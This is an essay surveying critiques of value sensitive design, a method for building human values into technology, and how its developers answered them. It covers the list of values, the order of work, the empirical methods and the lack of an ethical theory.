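# Critiques of value sensitive design and how its developers answered them

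## Value sensitive design as its critics found it

Value sensitive design is a method for identifying human values, such as privacy, trust or fairness, and building them into technology throughout the design process. Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning developed most of it at the University of Washington. Its main users are researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. From 2007 onwards other scholars, and eventually some people in the developers' own circle, argued that the method's list of values can keep designers from noticing what people care about, that it lacks an ethical theory, that it overstates the case for universal values, and that its published studies leave out the voices of the people they report on.

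The critics were addressing the method as its developers described it in papers from 2003 and 2006. In 2003, Friedman and Kahn published a chapter in a handbook of human-computer interaction, and Friedman, Kahn and Borning wrote a fuller draft, *Value Sensitive Design*. The final version, their chapter *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), was reprinted in collections in 2008 and 2013.

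### Origins and purpose

Friedman and Hendry's *Value Sensitive Design* (2019), the developers' own book, traces the method to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and Kahn asked what it means for people and for machines to be agents, and what follows for the design of computer systems. They ended it by calling for empirical work on how people reason about moral questions. Friedman named the approach in a 1996 magazine article. Three years later, she and Kahn joined Borning at the University of Washington, and the three founded the Value Sensitive Design Lab (the Lab) with support from the information school and the departments of psychology and computer science. Two workshops, in 1999 and 2000, drew a wider community to it. Nearly 30 people came to the second, from fields as different as computer security and philosophy.

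People had worried about values in computing long before the Lab existed. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in the 1950s against worshipping gadgets we had made ourselves, and by the 1990s many researchers were studying privacy, bias or informed consent, mostly one value at a time. Friedman and colleagues thought the field lacked an overarching framework for handling values in design. Research on computer-supported cooperative work dealt mainly with collaboration in the workplace, while participatory design, in which a system's future users help to design it, centred on participation and democracy. Value sensitive design was meant to cover all values, at home, in schools and in public life as well as at work, and to do so early enough to influence what engineers built.

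"All values" covered a great deal, because in 2006 the three authors defined a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Their examples range from children and friendship to morning tea and clean air. They then narrowed the emphasis to values with ethical import, meaning fairness, justice, human welfare and virtue. The definition itself did not include this restriction, and the developers later rewrote it.

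They also held that a technology's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, while the rest depends on how people use it. Values are therefore neither contained in a device nor simply imposed on it by society. For example, an online office calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail makes it easy to hold colleagues to account and hard to keep anything private. If features had no such effect, designers could do little to support particular values.

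### Three investigations, one browser

The method consists of three kinds of investigation, which researchers are supposed to repeat and combine during a project. The cookie study, an early proof of concept, used all three. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser so that the site can recognise the browser later. A third-party cookie comes from another company, often an advertiser, with content on the page. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of the websites that collected personally identifying information neither told users nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll that year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask.

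Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues began with a conceptual investigation, which analyzes, mostly without fieldwork, whom a technology affects and which values are at stake. They had already chosen informed consent as the value to study. They drew five criteria for it from the literature, including the Belmont Report, an American statement of principles for protecting research participants. Disclosure requires accurate information about the harms and benefits a person could reasonably expect, and comprehension requires that the person interpret it correctly. Voluntariness rules out coercion and control. Competence means the mental, emotional and physical capacity to consent, and agreement means a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and to withdraw later.

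The team then carried out a technical investigation, which involves studying or designing the features of a technology that support or hinder a value. They did both, first using the five criteria to assess successive versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer over five years beginning in 1995. The browsers had improved by making cookies more visible and giving users more ways to refuse them. But as of 1999, users still could not learn what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring, and those with Internet Explorer had to decline third-party cookies one at a time. By default, the browsers still accepted every cookie without notice, as they had in 1995.

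The team then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. In their version, a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red and the rest in green. Clicking an entry opened information about that cookie and controls for managing it.

An empirical investigation studies the people a technology affects, through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. In this project, the team ran evaluations during the technical work and found a problem that its five criteria for informed consent did not cover. People who face constant requests for consent over trivial matters may be numb by the time an important one arrives, or may be so annoyed that they accept or decline automatically. So the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. The developers call the method iterative because later evidence can change the original concept, as it did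 here. The evaluations helped the team decide how a browser should support informed consent, but they came too late to help decide whether informed consent was the right value to start from. Critics would later object to this order of work.

### Direct and indirect stakeholders

A conceptual investigation also has to identify the stakeholders. Direct stakeholders use a technology or its output, and indirect stakeholders are everyone else its use affects. Friedman and colleagues did not classify people this way in the cookie study, but the definitions apply there too. Anyone browsing the web is a direct stakeholder. If that person orders a present for a friend online, the friend is an indirect stakeholder, because the shop now has the friend's name and address.

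The developers' own example of indirect stakeholders was patients whose medical records are computerised. Designers had often built these record systems with insurance companies, hospitals, doctors and nurses in mind, and had given too little thought to patients' privacy. One person can be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder, like a city planner who works with a traffic simulation and also lives in the district where the new road will go. Since almost everyone is an indirect stakeholder in something, in 2006 the developers advised designers to give priority to people whom a system affects strongly, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat.

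The critics also drew on two other cases from the 2006 chapter. In the office window study, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues covered an office window with a large plasma screen showing live video of the fountain and plaza outside. They compared the screen's effects on people working in the office with the effects of the real window and of a blank covering. People crossing the plaza did not know that their images were on display. They were indirect stakeholders, so the researchers also surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30 in depth about privacy in public places.

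The other case was UrbanSim. *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System* (Borning, Friedman and Kahn, 2004) describes it as a simulation of how urban areas develop over 20 years or more, meant to help citizens and local governments make better-informed decisions about transport and land use. Its developers decided that the simulation itself should support fairness, accountability and democracy. They let the people of each region choose the indicators relevant to their own values, such as the acres of rural land built on each year.

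Both projects ran into value tensions, which are conflicts between values or between what different values require of a design. The screen might benefit an office worker while intruding on a stranger by the fountain. In the plaza survey, more women than men were concerned about such cameras, whether one person or millions would see the images. UrbanSim had to serve people who wanted walkable neighbourhoods and people who wanted room for business expansion, as well as advocates for property rights, open space and cheap housing. Friedman and colleagues advised designers to treat a tension as a constraint on the possible designs, and usually not as a choice of one value over the other. When a design that supports one value directly hinders another, they recommended extensive discussion among the stakeholders. They asked whether moral values should outweigh other kinds but gave no general answer.

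### The list of values

The 2006 chapter ends with practical advice. A project can start from a value, a technology or a context of use, whichever is most central to the work. The designer identifies the stakeholders, writes down the benefits and harms for each group, and matches these to values. Some matches are obvious, such as when a harm is an invasion of privacy, but others take more thought. If a view of the plaza lifts an office worker's mood, for example, that could bear on creativity, productivity and physical health as well as psychological welfare. The developers offered a list of values as a prompt for this step.

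Friedman and Kahn drew up the list in 2003, as *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. Under the heading of human values "with ethical import", the draft of that year has these twelve, here with the definitions in shortened form:

| Value | What the developers meant by it |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | Physical, material and psychological well-being |
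| Ownership and property | A right to possess, use and manage an object or information, to earn income from it and to bequeath it |
| Privacy | A person's claim or right to determine which information about them reaches others |
| Freedom from bias | Absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups, whether its source is social or technical |
| Universal usability | Everyone can use information technology successfully |
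| Trust | Expectations between people who can show good will, feel vulnerable and suffer betrayal |
| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act in ways that people believe will further their goals |
| Informed consent | Agreement that meets the five criteria from the cookie study |
| Accountability | The possibility of tracing an action to the person, people or institution behind it |
| Identity | People's sense of who they are over time, including what changes |
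| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Keeping ecosystems able to meet present needs without compromising future generations |

The 2006 version has a thirteenth, courtesy, which means treating people with politeness and consideration.

Both versions of the list carry two caveats. The values overlap, and each has its own entry only because it has its own literature. The list is also incomplete, and the authors doubted that any list could be complete, at least within a paper. They named compassion, humour, friendship and musicality among the many things they had left out. They also explained that the first nine values are based largely on two families of moral theory, deontology, which judges acts by duties and rights, and consequentialism, which judges them by their results. They chose the remaining values for their connection with system design.

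Friedman and colleagues softened their wording around the list between the draft and the 2006 version. In the draft, they suggested that the twelve values have "a distinctive claim on resources in the design process", and they printed the table before explaining the three investigations. In the 2006 version, they dropped that phrase, moved the table to the practical advice near the end, and presented it as a heuristic, "definitely not intended as a complete list". They had therefore already retreated a little before the main critiques appeared. Much of the later dispute over the list was about whether designers given a ready-made table would pay attention to the caveats.

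### Who the critics were

Two of the four main critiques came from outside the Lab. Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche, who published theirs in 2009, were at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta. Noëmi Manders-Huits, who wrote *What values in design?* (2011), was in the Ethics and Philosophy of Technology group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Friedman and Hendry mention an exchange of ideas between the Lab and Delft, however, and list Manders-Huits among the participants in a workshop they helped to organise in Leiden in 2016 on the method's next decade.

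The other two critiques came from people much closer to value sensitive design. Borning, a founder of the Lab, wrote his in 2012 with Michael Muller, a researcher with a background in participatory design. They called for a more temperate position on universal values. Borning was correcting his own work, since he had co-written both the 2003 draft and the 2006 chapter. The Lab includes their paper in its catalogue, *All publications, sorted by year*.

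Janet Davis and Lisa Nathan, whose review of the method appeared online in 2014 and in print in 2015, were among the first doctoral students the founders trained. Davis wrote her 2006 thesis on how people interact with UrbanSim's indicators. In 2007, Nathan and Friedman began work on information systems for problems that will outlast a single human life. Davis and Nathan had both left the Lab by the time they wrote the review.

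Some of the criticism is therefore also self-revision, which affects how much weight it deserves. Borning, Davis and Nathan had seen the projects from the inside and knew of debates that never reached the published papers, but their years of work on the approach probably inclined them towards repairing it. Outsiders had less reason to be gentle, though they knew less about the Lab's daily work. A complaint made by both groups is hard to attribute to either ignorance of the method or loyalty to it.

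## Lists of values, the order of work and the choice of methods

In their 2009 paper, Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche accepted the purpose of value sensitive design but objected to its list of values, its order of work and its thin advice on fieldwork. They doubted that caveats printed beside a table of values would change how designers used the table.

The three objections are linked. A designer who arrives on site with a list of a dozen values will probably recognise those values in what people tell her and miss others that aren't on the list. Starting with conceptual work makes this more likely, because the team decides what matters before it meets anyone. A team that hoped to correct this bias through fieldwork would find little in the developers' papers about which kinds of fieldwork to do.

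Le Dantec and colleagues did not think the method's iterative design would correct what an earlier round had missed, because each new round starts from the concepts of the last one and researchers tend to write their interview questions around those concepts. The cookie study fits this complaint fairly well, since its evaluations refined the team's idea of informed consent but did not test the choice of that value.

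The developers already knew of the worry about categories. Le Dantec and colleagues cited Lucy Suchman's essay "Do Categories Have Politics?", which criticised software that made office workers label their messages as requests, promises and so on. Suchman thought such labels gave managers a means of control. Friedman had included the essay in a book she edited in 1997.

The critics' remedy was to reverse the order. Researchers would go into the field first and find out what people in that setting value, which the critics called value discovery. The list would come out afterwards, as an aid to analysing what the fieldwork had found. (Philosophers would later object that values discovered this way may be mere preferences.)

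### Three studies with photographs

Le Dantec and colleagues reported three studies to show that this could work. The studies used photo elicitation, a technique from visual sociology in which people are interviewed about photographs. A photograph gives people something to talk about besides the interviewer's questions. If they took it themselves, it also records what they thought was worth showing.

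In one study, homeless people photographed their own lives and then discussed the pictures with the researchers. In another, the researchers chose the photographs and used them to ask people about RFID tags, small chips that identify an object by radio. In the last, older homemakers talked with the researchers over a scrapbook. That study drew on earlier work by Wyche, Phoebe Sengers and Rebecca Grinter on how designers can use the past.

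The results support the argument unevenly. The RFID study mostly found values that were already on the list, so a team using the developers' table might have missed little. This may be because the researchers chose the pictures, which partly shaped what people discussed. It could equally be because people had been arguing about RFID and privacy for years. Le Dantec and colleagues also acknowledged that many of the other values they found can be connected to the list.

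That concession weakens their argument less than it seems to, because a value can fit the list afterwards even if the list would not have led anyone to look for it. Dignity, which Le Dantec and Keith Edwards had put in the title of a 2008 paper on technology and homelessness, has no entry in the table. A designer who already knew that it mattered could file it under courtesy, identity or psychological welfare, but one who began with courtesy might never have asked the questions that brought it up.

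The three studies show that researchers can find values without the list, but none compared a team that began with it to a team that did not. It is therefore unknown whether researchers find more values, or more important ones, without it.

### Did the developers fix the order?

The developers think the critics misread them on the order of work. In a note to their 2019 book, Friedman and Hendry called it "an error" to claim that a team must begin with a conceptual investigation. They wrote that a team may begin with any of the three kinds of investigation.

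The 2006 chapter partly supports both sides. Friedman and colleagues left the starting point open and did not insist that conceptual work come first. But most of the steps they described were conceptual. They placed the search for stakeholders within "the initial conceptual investigation" and directed designers to the philosophical literature to analyse the key values they had identified.

The developers gave advice on interviewing only near the end of the chapter. They warned against relying on direct questions about what trust or privacy is, because people hold many ideas they cannot directly reflect on. They preferred to ask about a hypothetical situation or an everyday event, and they thought it important to work out beforehand what the topic covers. This advice is sensible for studying a value one has already chosen, but it is not much help in choosing one.

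Their own example shows how much a good interviewer can learn within those limits. An older person dislikes the idea of a video system in her home. Asked why, she says she doesn't mind her family knowing she has visitors, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why again, she explains that she might have a new friend, and that it's not their business. With two plain questions, the interviewer has discovered a conflict between the family's wish to know that she is all right and her wish to control what they learn. The conflict still concerns privacy, however, which is on the list.

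Friedman and Hendry also reported that work on human-robot interaction, homeless young people and privacy in public places started with empirical investigations. Work on security for mobile devices and on a groupware system called CodeCOOP, they said, started with technical ones.

Some of these examples are weaker than they look. The research on privacy in public belonged to the office window project, which the developers described in 2006 as starting with a conceptual investigation based on psychological studies of contact with nature. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) reports that at least one study of homeless young people began with a population and a value, safety, so those researchers may have gone into the field early, but they had already chosen to ask about safety.

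The order of work in CodeCOOP is harder to classify. In *Twenty years of value sensitive design* (2018), Till Winkler and Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business reviewed two decades of projects and classified this one as starting with conceptual work. If careful readers can disagree about which step came first, a project's apparent order may depend partly on how its authors wrote it up.

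The critics were therefore wrong to say that value sensitive design requires conceptual work to come first, but the 2006 instructions would lead most designers to do it in that order. In the 2017 survey, the developers still thought it typically helpful to identify stakeholders through an initial conceptual investigation, then confirm or revise the result by asking people.

### The reply on lists

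Friedman and Hendry conceded more about the list itself. They accepted that any list risks privileging the values on it and the groups who feel well reflected in it, and that stakeholders could draw up their own. But they thought that having no list would also have drawbacks, because each new team would have to spend time identifying and defining values from scratch. Omitting a list would also miss a chance to establish that values belong in the design process at all. This concern was more pressing in 2003, when, as they recalled, human values received very little attention or money.

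They also returned to the 2003 sentence about a claim on resources in the design process. They explained that Friedman and Kahn had meant that human values in general have such a claim, not the twelve in particular, and called the original wording "unfortunately ambiguous". This is a generous reading, since the passage introduces twelve specific values and then refers to "these values", and most readers would have taken the claim to be about the twelve. The correction does, however, make clear what the developers now believe.

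Friedman and Hendry compared the dispute to one within the capabilities approach, which judges how people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum endorses a definite list of capabilities and wants every country to write it into its constitution. The economist Amartya Sen has been vaguer, and some interpreters take him to hold that each group should select and rank its own. The developers ask for much less than Nussbaum, since their list is meant only to remind designers of values to consider, and designers can ignore it.

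The list's modest purpose makes it easier to defend, but is also a reason to revise it freely, which the developers have not done. They reprinted the 2006 table in the book with the same thirteen values but, unfortunately, without the column of references that connected each value to the earlier work a list is meant to save people from repeating. They thought practice might be the best way to settle the remaining tension, and referred readers to Borning and Muller, who wanted anyone who writes such a list to say who they are.

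The advice accompanying the table changed more. In 2006, the developers' practical steps gave one main way to identify values, which was to start from the harms and benefits to stakeholders. In the 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues described several ways, including "values discovery" with direct and indirect stakeholders. They presented such fieldwork as a complement to conceptual work, and warned that people can misuse a list to favour some values over others that may be equally important. This is close to what Le Dantec and colleagues wanted, except that the developers did not say fieldwork should come first.

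### From 14 methods to 17

Le Dantec and colleagues had also asked for more guidance on empirical tools. Friedman and Hendry were "hesitant to be overly prescriptive" and replied that any reasonable method from the social sciences would do, provided it suited the project and the stage of the work. Yet by then the developers had begun to publish a catalogue of methods. The 2017 survey describes 14, and the 2019 book describes 17.

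Several of the methods are ways of learning what people value without asking them to name their values. One is the value sketch, which participants draw. In a study of web security, some people drew a secure connection as encryption protecting information in transit, while others drew a box around a place on the web. Value scenarios are short stories about a technology in use, including its indirect stakeholders and long-term effects. Researchers can write them, but in one project homeless young people wrote their own, about mobile phones and safety.

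The ethnographic method takes longer. Nathan used it to study two eco-villages, one well established and the other just forming. In the newer village, email sometimes conflicted with a commitment to equal access to information, because some members had little money or technical skill.

Other methods are used once the values are known. In one of them, scalable information dimensions, researchers ask the same question at different levels of detail. For example, they asked people how comfortable they would be with searching public records by state, then by city, neighbourhood, home address and full name. Another method, value dams and flows, is used to choose among design options when values conflict. The team first removes every option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly opposes, then favours those that many people like. Projects have set the removal threshold at around 7 to 10%,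 but Friedman and colleagues called the right figure an open research question.

Eleven of the 14 methods in the survey are based at least partly on work published before 2009. The Lab therefore already had many of these methods when Le Dantec and colleagues complained, but they were described in separate papers on particular projects, and nobody had surveyed them. A newcomer reading only the 2006 chapter would have found a long list of social science techniques and a page or so about interviews. The complaint was a fair criticism of the guidance but less fair to what the Lab could do.

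Photo elicitation is in neither version of the catalogue. The developers included only methods that someone had invented or substantially adapted for studying values in technology, and left out standard ones such as diary studies and observation. The catalogue is therefore a good record of the approach's own contributions, but it is less useful for a designer who wants help choosing among all the methods available, which is what the critics had in mind.

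The three additions in 2019 don't fill this gap. Stakeholder tokens are a playful kit for working out who is affected by a technology, how those people are related and who has been left out. The other two are a timeline and a set of co-design activities that get participants to think about future generations.

The Envisioning Cards, which the developers published in 2011, are a better answer to the objection about lists. The 32 cards are divided into four groups: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness. Each has a title and an evocative picture on one side and a theme with a short design activity on the other. Titles include "Reappropriation", "Political Realities" and "Perceptions of a Value".

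The table lists values that a designer should consider, while an Envisioning Card gives her an activity and leaves her and the people she works with to supply many of the values themselves. In one project, homeless young people, service providers and police officers designed ways to use mobile phones for safety. Partway through, the researchers gave them prompts to make them reconsider their designs, including an Envisioning Card and a scenario that a homeless young person had written. When stakeholders write the prompts, researchers have less control over what the group thinks about.

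The developers still chose the 32 themes on the cards, so anyone worried about categories could worry about these too. But only one of the four groups concerns values, and a bad card probably does less harm than a missing row in a table that people treat as complete. Friedman and colleagues cite two other uses of the cards, a professional workshop on persuasion profiling and an analysis of cloud computing. These uses show that the cards are versatile, but not whether people with the cards notice more than people with the table.

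### What the published projects report

Both sides in this dispute made assumptions about how designers behave, and reviews of published projects provide a rough check on them. Winkler and Spiekermann found 229 publications from 1996 to 2016 and were able to read 219. Of those 219, 106 applied none of the three investigations, and another 63 only conceptualised values. Just 17 used all three investigations to develop a technology.

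Sixteen of the 17 projects began with conceptual work. The exception was a study of why people contribute to Wikipedia. Seven projects moved from conceptual to technical work before consulting people. Only four reported any iteration, which Winkler and Spiekermann found "alarming" because they think iteration is what connects the three investigations.

The developers' own record is similar, so the pattern is not limited to newcomers who had not understood the method. Friedman or Borning co-wrote nine of the 17 papers. Winkler and Spiekermann classified all nine projects as beginning with conceptual work and three as reporting iteration. This supports the critics' claims that the concepts come first in practice and that iteration should not be relied on to correct them. The sample biases the result somewhat because it excludes projects that began with fieldwork and never built anything.

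The review also supports the complaint about guidance. Only three projects described a specific method for identifying stakeholders, and 11 reported their empirical work well enough for others to repeat it. Seven acknowledged that values might conflict, but value dams and flows was the only structured procedure any of them offered for handling such conflicts.

According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, a later review by Gerdes and Frandsen (2023) covered almost three decades of work and concluded that researchers often neglect the technical investigations. If that is right, many projects discuss values at length but never design anything, and changing the order of the first two steps would not help them much.

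In *Toward a Clearer Process*, Christina Cociancig and Hendrik Heuer did not find the same neglect in their own field. They narrowed 474 publications from 2000 to 2024 down to 37 studies that applied the method to AI. Of these, 34 included conceptual work and 21 carried out all three investigations. Only one reported revisiting any phase of the design.

That last figure probably understates how much iteration took place, because researchers often leave false starts and second attempts out of their papers. The count also depends on how iteration is defined. Cociancig and Heuer mention several studies in which researchers refined prototypes after feedback from users or designers, which many people would call iteration.

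To examine the method in its original form, the review excluded studies that extended it or absorbed parts of it into another method. It could easily have missed a team that had taken the critics' advice and rebuilt the process around fieldwork.

Their evidence on the list of values is mixed. Autonomy appeared in 17 of the 37 studies and privacy in 15, while universal usability appeared in none. Researchers took most of the listed values more often from the literature or their own framework than from the people they studied, although autonomy and trust came from both about equally. They also worked with values outside the list, including justice, reliability, transparency and efficiency.

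When values did come from users, they were often more specific versions of values already on the list, such as "teen privacy" or "teen autonomy" in a study of online safety apps. Something similar happened in the RFID study. The list includes privacy, but a designer has to talk to teenagers to learn what privacy means to someone whose parents have installed such an app.

Winkler and Spiekermann advise teams that cannot iterate to do the conceptual work first, then the empirical, then the technical. Cociancig and Heuer also prefer to start with concepts, because these lay the groundwork for everything else. But Cociancig and Heuer did not test this order against starting with fieldwork, and Winkler and Spiekermann could not have done so, because only one of their 17 projects started that way.

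## Whether the method needs an ethical theory

Designers who know what people value, whether from fieldwork or from a list, still have to decide which of those values a technology should support. Several philosophers argue that value sensitive design gives designers no basis for deciding because it has no ethical theory, a general account of what makes acts or arrangements right or good.

In *Ethics and technology design* (2007), Anders Albrechtslund of Aalborg University asked whether someone could use the method to put the values of Nazi Germany into practice. He accepted that its developers intended nothing of the kind. They said they drew on ethical theory and universal values, but he couldn't tell which theories or values they meant. Unless they specified these, the method looked to him like a "neutral" tool that people could use for any cause.

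Friedman and Hendry think the method has some moral content, because a team that engages direct and indirect stakeholders extends "human dignity and moral standing" to them. They have a point, since engineers building a population register for a regime that persecutes a minority would have to list that minority among the indirect stakeholders and write down the harms to them. But the method doesn't specify how much weight those harms must get, so the engineers could complete every step and still build the register. Stating an ethical theory would not stop them either, since people with bad aims can pick a bad theory, but it would expose their reasoning to criticism.

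Albrechtslund gave the Nazi example only a paragraph. He was more worried about what he called the positivist problem, the assumption that people will use a technology more or less as its designers intended. Following the philosopher Don Ihde, he described technologies as multistable, meaning that the same object can have many different uses. A screwdriver can be a tent peg or a weapon. The Lab designed its office screen as a substitute for a window, but a screen with a camera also lets users store, enlarge and pass on pictures of people in the plaza. He feared that people would examine a technology less if they thought it was ethically foolproof.

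This argument also implies that an ethical theory could help a team judge only the uses the team has foreseen. Friedman and Hendry agree that designers cannot foresee every use, and they recommend value scenarios and the Envisioning Cards for foreseeing more of them.

### What Manders-Huits found missing

Manders-Huits made a fuller case in her 2011 article, also a chapter of her thesis, *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology*. She asked whether value sensitive design could serve as a method of ethics. The developers had invited this high standard by promising to account for human values in a "principled and comprehensive manner".

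Manders-Huits's first objection was that the method has no systematic way to find out whom a product affects and how badly, and doesn't indicate how much stakeholder input is enough. A team that wants a fair product can't stop after consulting the obvious groups, as a company that only wants a profitable one could. Identifying everyone affected, and how badly, also gets harder as technologies get more complex. Winkler and Spiekermann's later review supports her, since few of the projects they examined described a specific method for identifying stakeholders.

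Manders-Huits then turned to interviews and surveys. She imagined a website that advises patients with aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in blood vessels, about their care. Patients fill in a questionnaire but cannot see how the system reaches its advice or what the alternatives are. If many of them tell researchers they fear for their autonomy, they may be mistaken about how the system works, mean different things by autonomy, or change their minds after using it. In a real study of web users by Friedman, Helen Nissenbaum and colleagues, 67% expressed fears about security and 49% about privacy. Manders-Huits asked whether the 67% all had the same idea of security, and how their fears compared with the fears about privacy. She wanted this part of the method to be a discussion in which people could question one another's views, not a survey.

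A careful interviewer could meet much of this complaint by asking people what they mean. Her next objection, about the step from "is" to "ought", applies even to perfect interviews. If 80% of patients want a feature, it doesn't follow that the system should have it. Designers need a further premise, such as that a medical system ought to give patients what they want unless this harms someone else. In her view, designers who use the method risk skipping that premise, because the method seems to rest on the assumption that a team will know what to do once it knows what people value.

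In 2006, Friedman and colleagues, who developed the method, acknowledged that "is" does not imply "ought", and called inferring "ought" from "is" the naturalistic fallacy. (Many philosophers reserve that name for a different error, which G. E. Moore described in 1903, of defining "good" as a natural property such as pleasure.) But in the next sentence, Friedman and colleagues wrote that values "depend substantively on the interests and desires of human beings". Manders-Huits considered this sociology rather than ethics, because what people in a given culture desire is still only a fact about them.

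She was right about the sentence, but her objection weakens the method less than she supposed. The developers never told designers to build whatever a survey favoured. A team that states its premise commits no fallacy, but the method doesn't require teams to state one.

She also found no way of separating "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims". UrbanSim, for instance, let people choose the indicators that reflected their own values, whatever those were. She thought the definitions in the list of values were too general to help. The definition of autonomy, for example, could cover the pursuit of almost any goal.

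The developers had more to offer here than she acknowledged. Friedman and Hendry recall that in 1997 Friedman adopted a distinction between moral, conventional and personal judgements from the psychologist Elliot Turiel, one of her teachers. A judgement is moral if people defend it by appeal to justice, fairness, rights or welfare. It is conventional if it concerns shared habits that help social life run smoothly, and personal if people regard the matter as their own business. Most people in Western societies think wearing a bathrobe is a personal choice, but many would see wearing one to a dignitary's funeral as a moral offence because it shows disrespect.

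A researcher could use this distinction to sort what people say in interviews. But it only identifies which values people treat as moral, not whether they are right to do so, since defenders of racial segregation also talked about rights.

The last gap Manders-Huits identified was that the method gives no principle for ranking values when they conflict. The designers of the aneurysm website, for example, have to consider whether patients and doctors can trust it, whether it protects medical data, whether a drug company has biased its advice, and how far patients can express their own wishes. It is also unclear whether a majority of the stakeholders or the designers should decide when these considerations conflict.

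Her remedy, "value-conscious design", would extend value sensitive design. A team would first state its aims and whether it cared about values in general or mainly about moral ones. It would then name its ethical theory. For each project, it would specify whose values it was considering, which empirical methods it was using, and how it would use the results to reach a decision. A "values advocate" on the team would justify the choice of stakeholders, point out conflicts between values and question design decisions.

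Manders-Huits already knew something about how hard this could be. In *Values and Pragmatic Action* (2009), she and Michael Zimmer described two attempts to bring ethical expertise into technical design teams. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a structured review from 2021, lists the challenges they discussed as competing values, the role of the advocate and the justification of a framework of values. The last challenge complicates her remedy, because a team adopts an ethical theory to justify its choice of values, but its advocate must first justify the theory to the engineers.

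### An apartment building with cameras

Suppose a team is designing an entry system for an apartment building, and most residents say they want cameras in the lobby to keep out unwelcome visitors.

With good interviews, the team could learn that the wish began with thefts from the mail room, and that people mean different things by "unwelcome". Some mean thieves, while others mean a neighbour's teenage friends or a man who sleeps in the lobby in winter. The team could also interview visitors and learn that many of them dislike the idea. But even after learning who wants what and why, the team would not know whether the wish to keep out the teenagers deserves the same support as the wish to keep out thieves, or any support.

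Someone applying a duty-based theory, such as Kant's, would examine the residents' reasons and what they owe to other people. The residents can claim protection from theft, and could accept the same rule in every building they visit. But they owe visitors respect, so they should not secretly film them or keep a record of whom a neighbour sees. Disliking teenagers gives them no right to turn away a neighbour's guests, even if everyone else in the building agrees. The team might therefore put a visible camera by the mail room, delete the footage after a few days and give nobody the power to bar a guest.

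The philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed discourse ethics, which holds that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion decided by argument rather than power. On this view, the team would have to bring residents, visitors, couriers and, if possible, the man in the lobby into one discussion. Neither the team's own principles, however good, nor a vote among the residents would be enough to settle the matter. The discussion might lead to the same camera by the mail room, or to the conclusion that the room only needs a better lock.

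An ethical theory would give the team a reason to discount some of what people want, which interviews could not. The team would still have to make design decisions. A Kantian would have to work out how long "a few days" is, and a follower of Habermas would have to decide who speaks for the people who don't turn up.

### Value dams and flows

The Lab has its own procedure for conflicts like this one, called value dams and flows. Jessica Miller, Friedman and colleagues presented it in 2007 in their paper on CodeCOOP, a system that let a company's employees share code and answer one another's questions. The team removes dams, which are features that a few people strongly oppose, and favours flows, which are popular features.

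Friedman and Hendry advise against asking people to balance two values in the abstract, for example by setting a slider between reputation and trust. They prefer to ask about a particular feature, such as whether people would be less inclined to trust an anonymous reply to a question, with agreement rated from 1 to 5.

Designers remove dams largely for practical reasons, since a few determined opponents can stop a system from being widely adopted. The CodeCOOP team designed the system's features together with management's performance incentives so that employees would adopt it. The procedure therefore measures acceptance. In *What is Design for Values?*, the Delft Design for Values institute distinguishes social acceptance from moral acceptability and wants designers to aim for both, which means scrutinising stakeholders' values as well as recording them.

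The difference matters whenever people oppose a feature for a bad reason. If 10% of a company's staff strongly oppose a log of accounting changes because they have been falsifying the accounts, the log counts as a dam and the team should remove it. In the apartment building, cameras might not count as a dam if the team surveyed only residents, but they might well if it also surveyed regular visitors.

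Even so, the procedure has some moral merit. Unlike a plain vote, it lets a small minority block what a majority wants, and people who strongly oppose a feature often do so because it would hurt them. It resembles T. M. Scanlon's test, which judges principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. But Scanlon counts only reasonable objections, and a five-point scale measures how strongly people object, not how good their reasons are.

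### Which theory, and who chooses it

Those who want the method to have an ethical theory disagree about where it should come from. Some researchers have chosen one to suit the project. In 2013, Aimee van Wynsberghe applied care ethics, which puts relationships and responsibilities before rights, to robots in health care. She compared an autonomous robot that lifts patients with an exoskeleton that a human carer operates. In care ethics, a designer has to ask how each machine affects the relationship between carer and patient, even if both machines lift equally safely.

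Mary Cummings recommended value sensitive design as a road map for engineers with no training in ethics. Manders-Huits doubted that the method was enough, and Cummings's own example supports that doubt. In 2006 Cummings applied two principles to a hypothetical system for commanding and controlling weapons, and both came from just war theory rather than from value sensitive design. The principle of discrimination forbids attacks aimed at civilians, and proportionality forbids harm to them that is excessive for the military gain.

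Choosing an ethical theory for each project works best in fields that already have a developed ethics. An engineer designing a weapon can consult centuries of argument about killing in war, but an engineer designing a shared office calendar will find little written about its ethics.

In 2011 Fahri Yetim proposed that discourse ethics could serve for any project, because he wanted to apply it to the design process itself. Borning and colleagues had already used it to help make UrbanSim legitimate to the public, but Yetim thought they had not done enough about the legitimacy of their design process. If everyone a technology affects should have a say, designers need a way to find those people, so he recommended a set of Werner Ulrich's questions about a project's sources of motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. The team answers each question both as things are and as they ought to be.

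Yetim's proposal responds well to Manders-Huits because it gives designers a procedure for identifying stakeholders and requires them to keep "is" and "ought" apart. Yetim admitted that no project can include everyone, and that people's values and their understanding of a technology change over time. He therefore wanted systems to include tools that let people keep raising objections after release.

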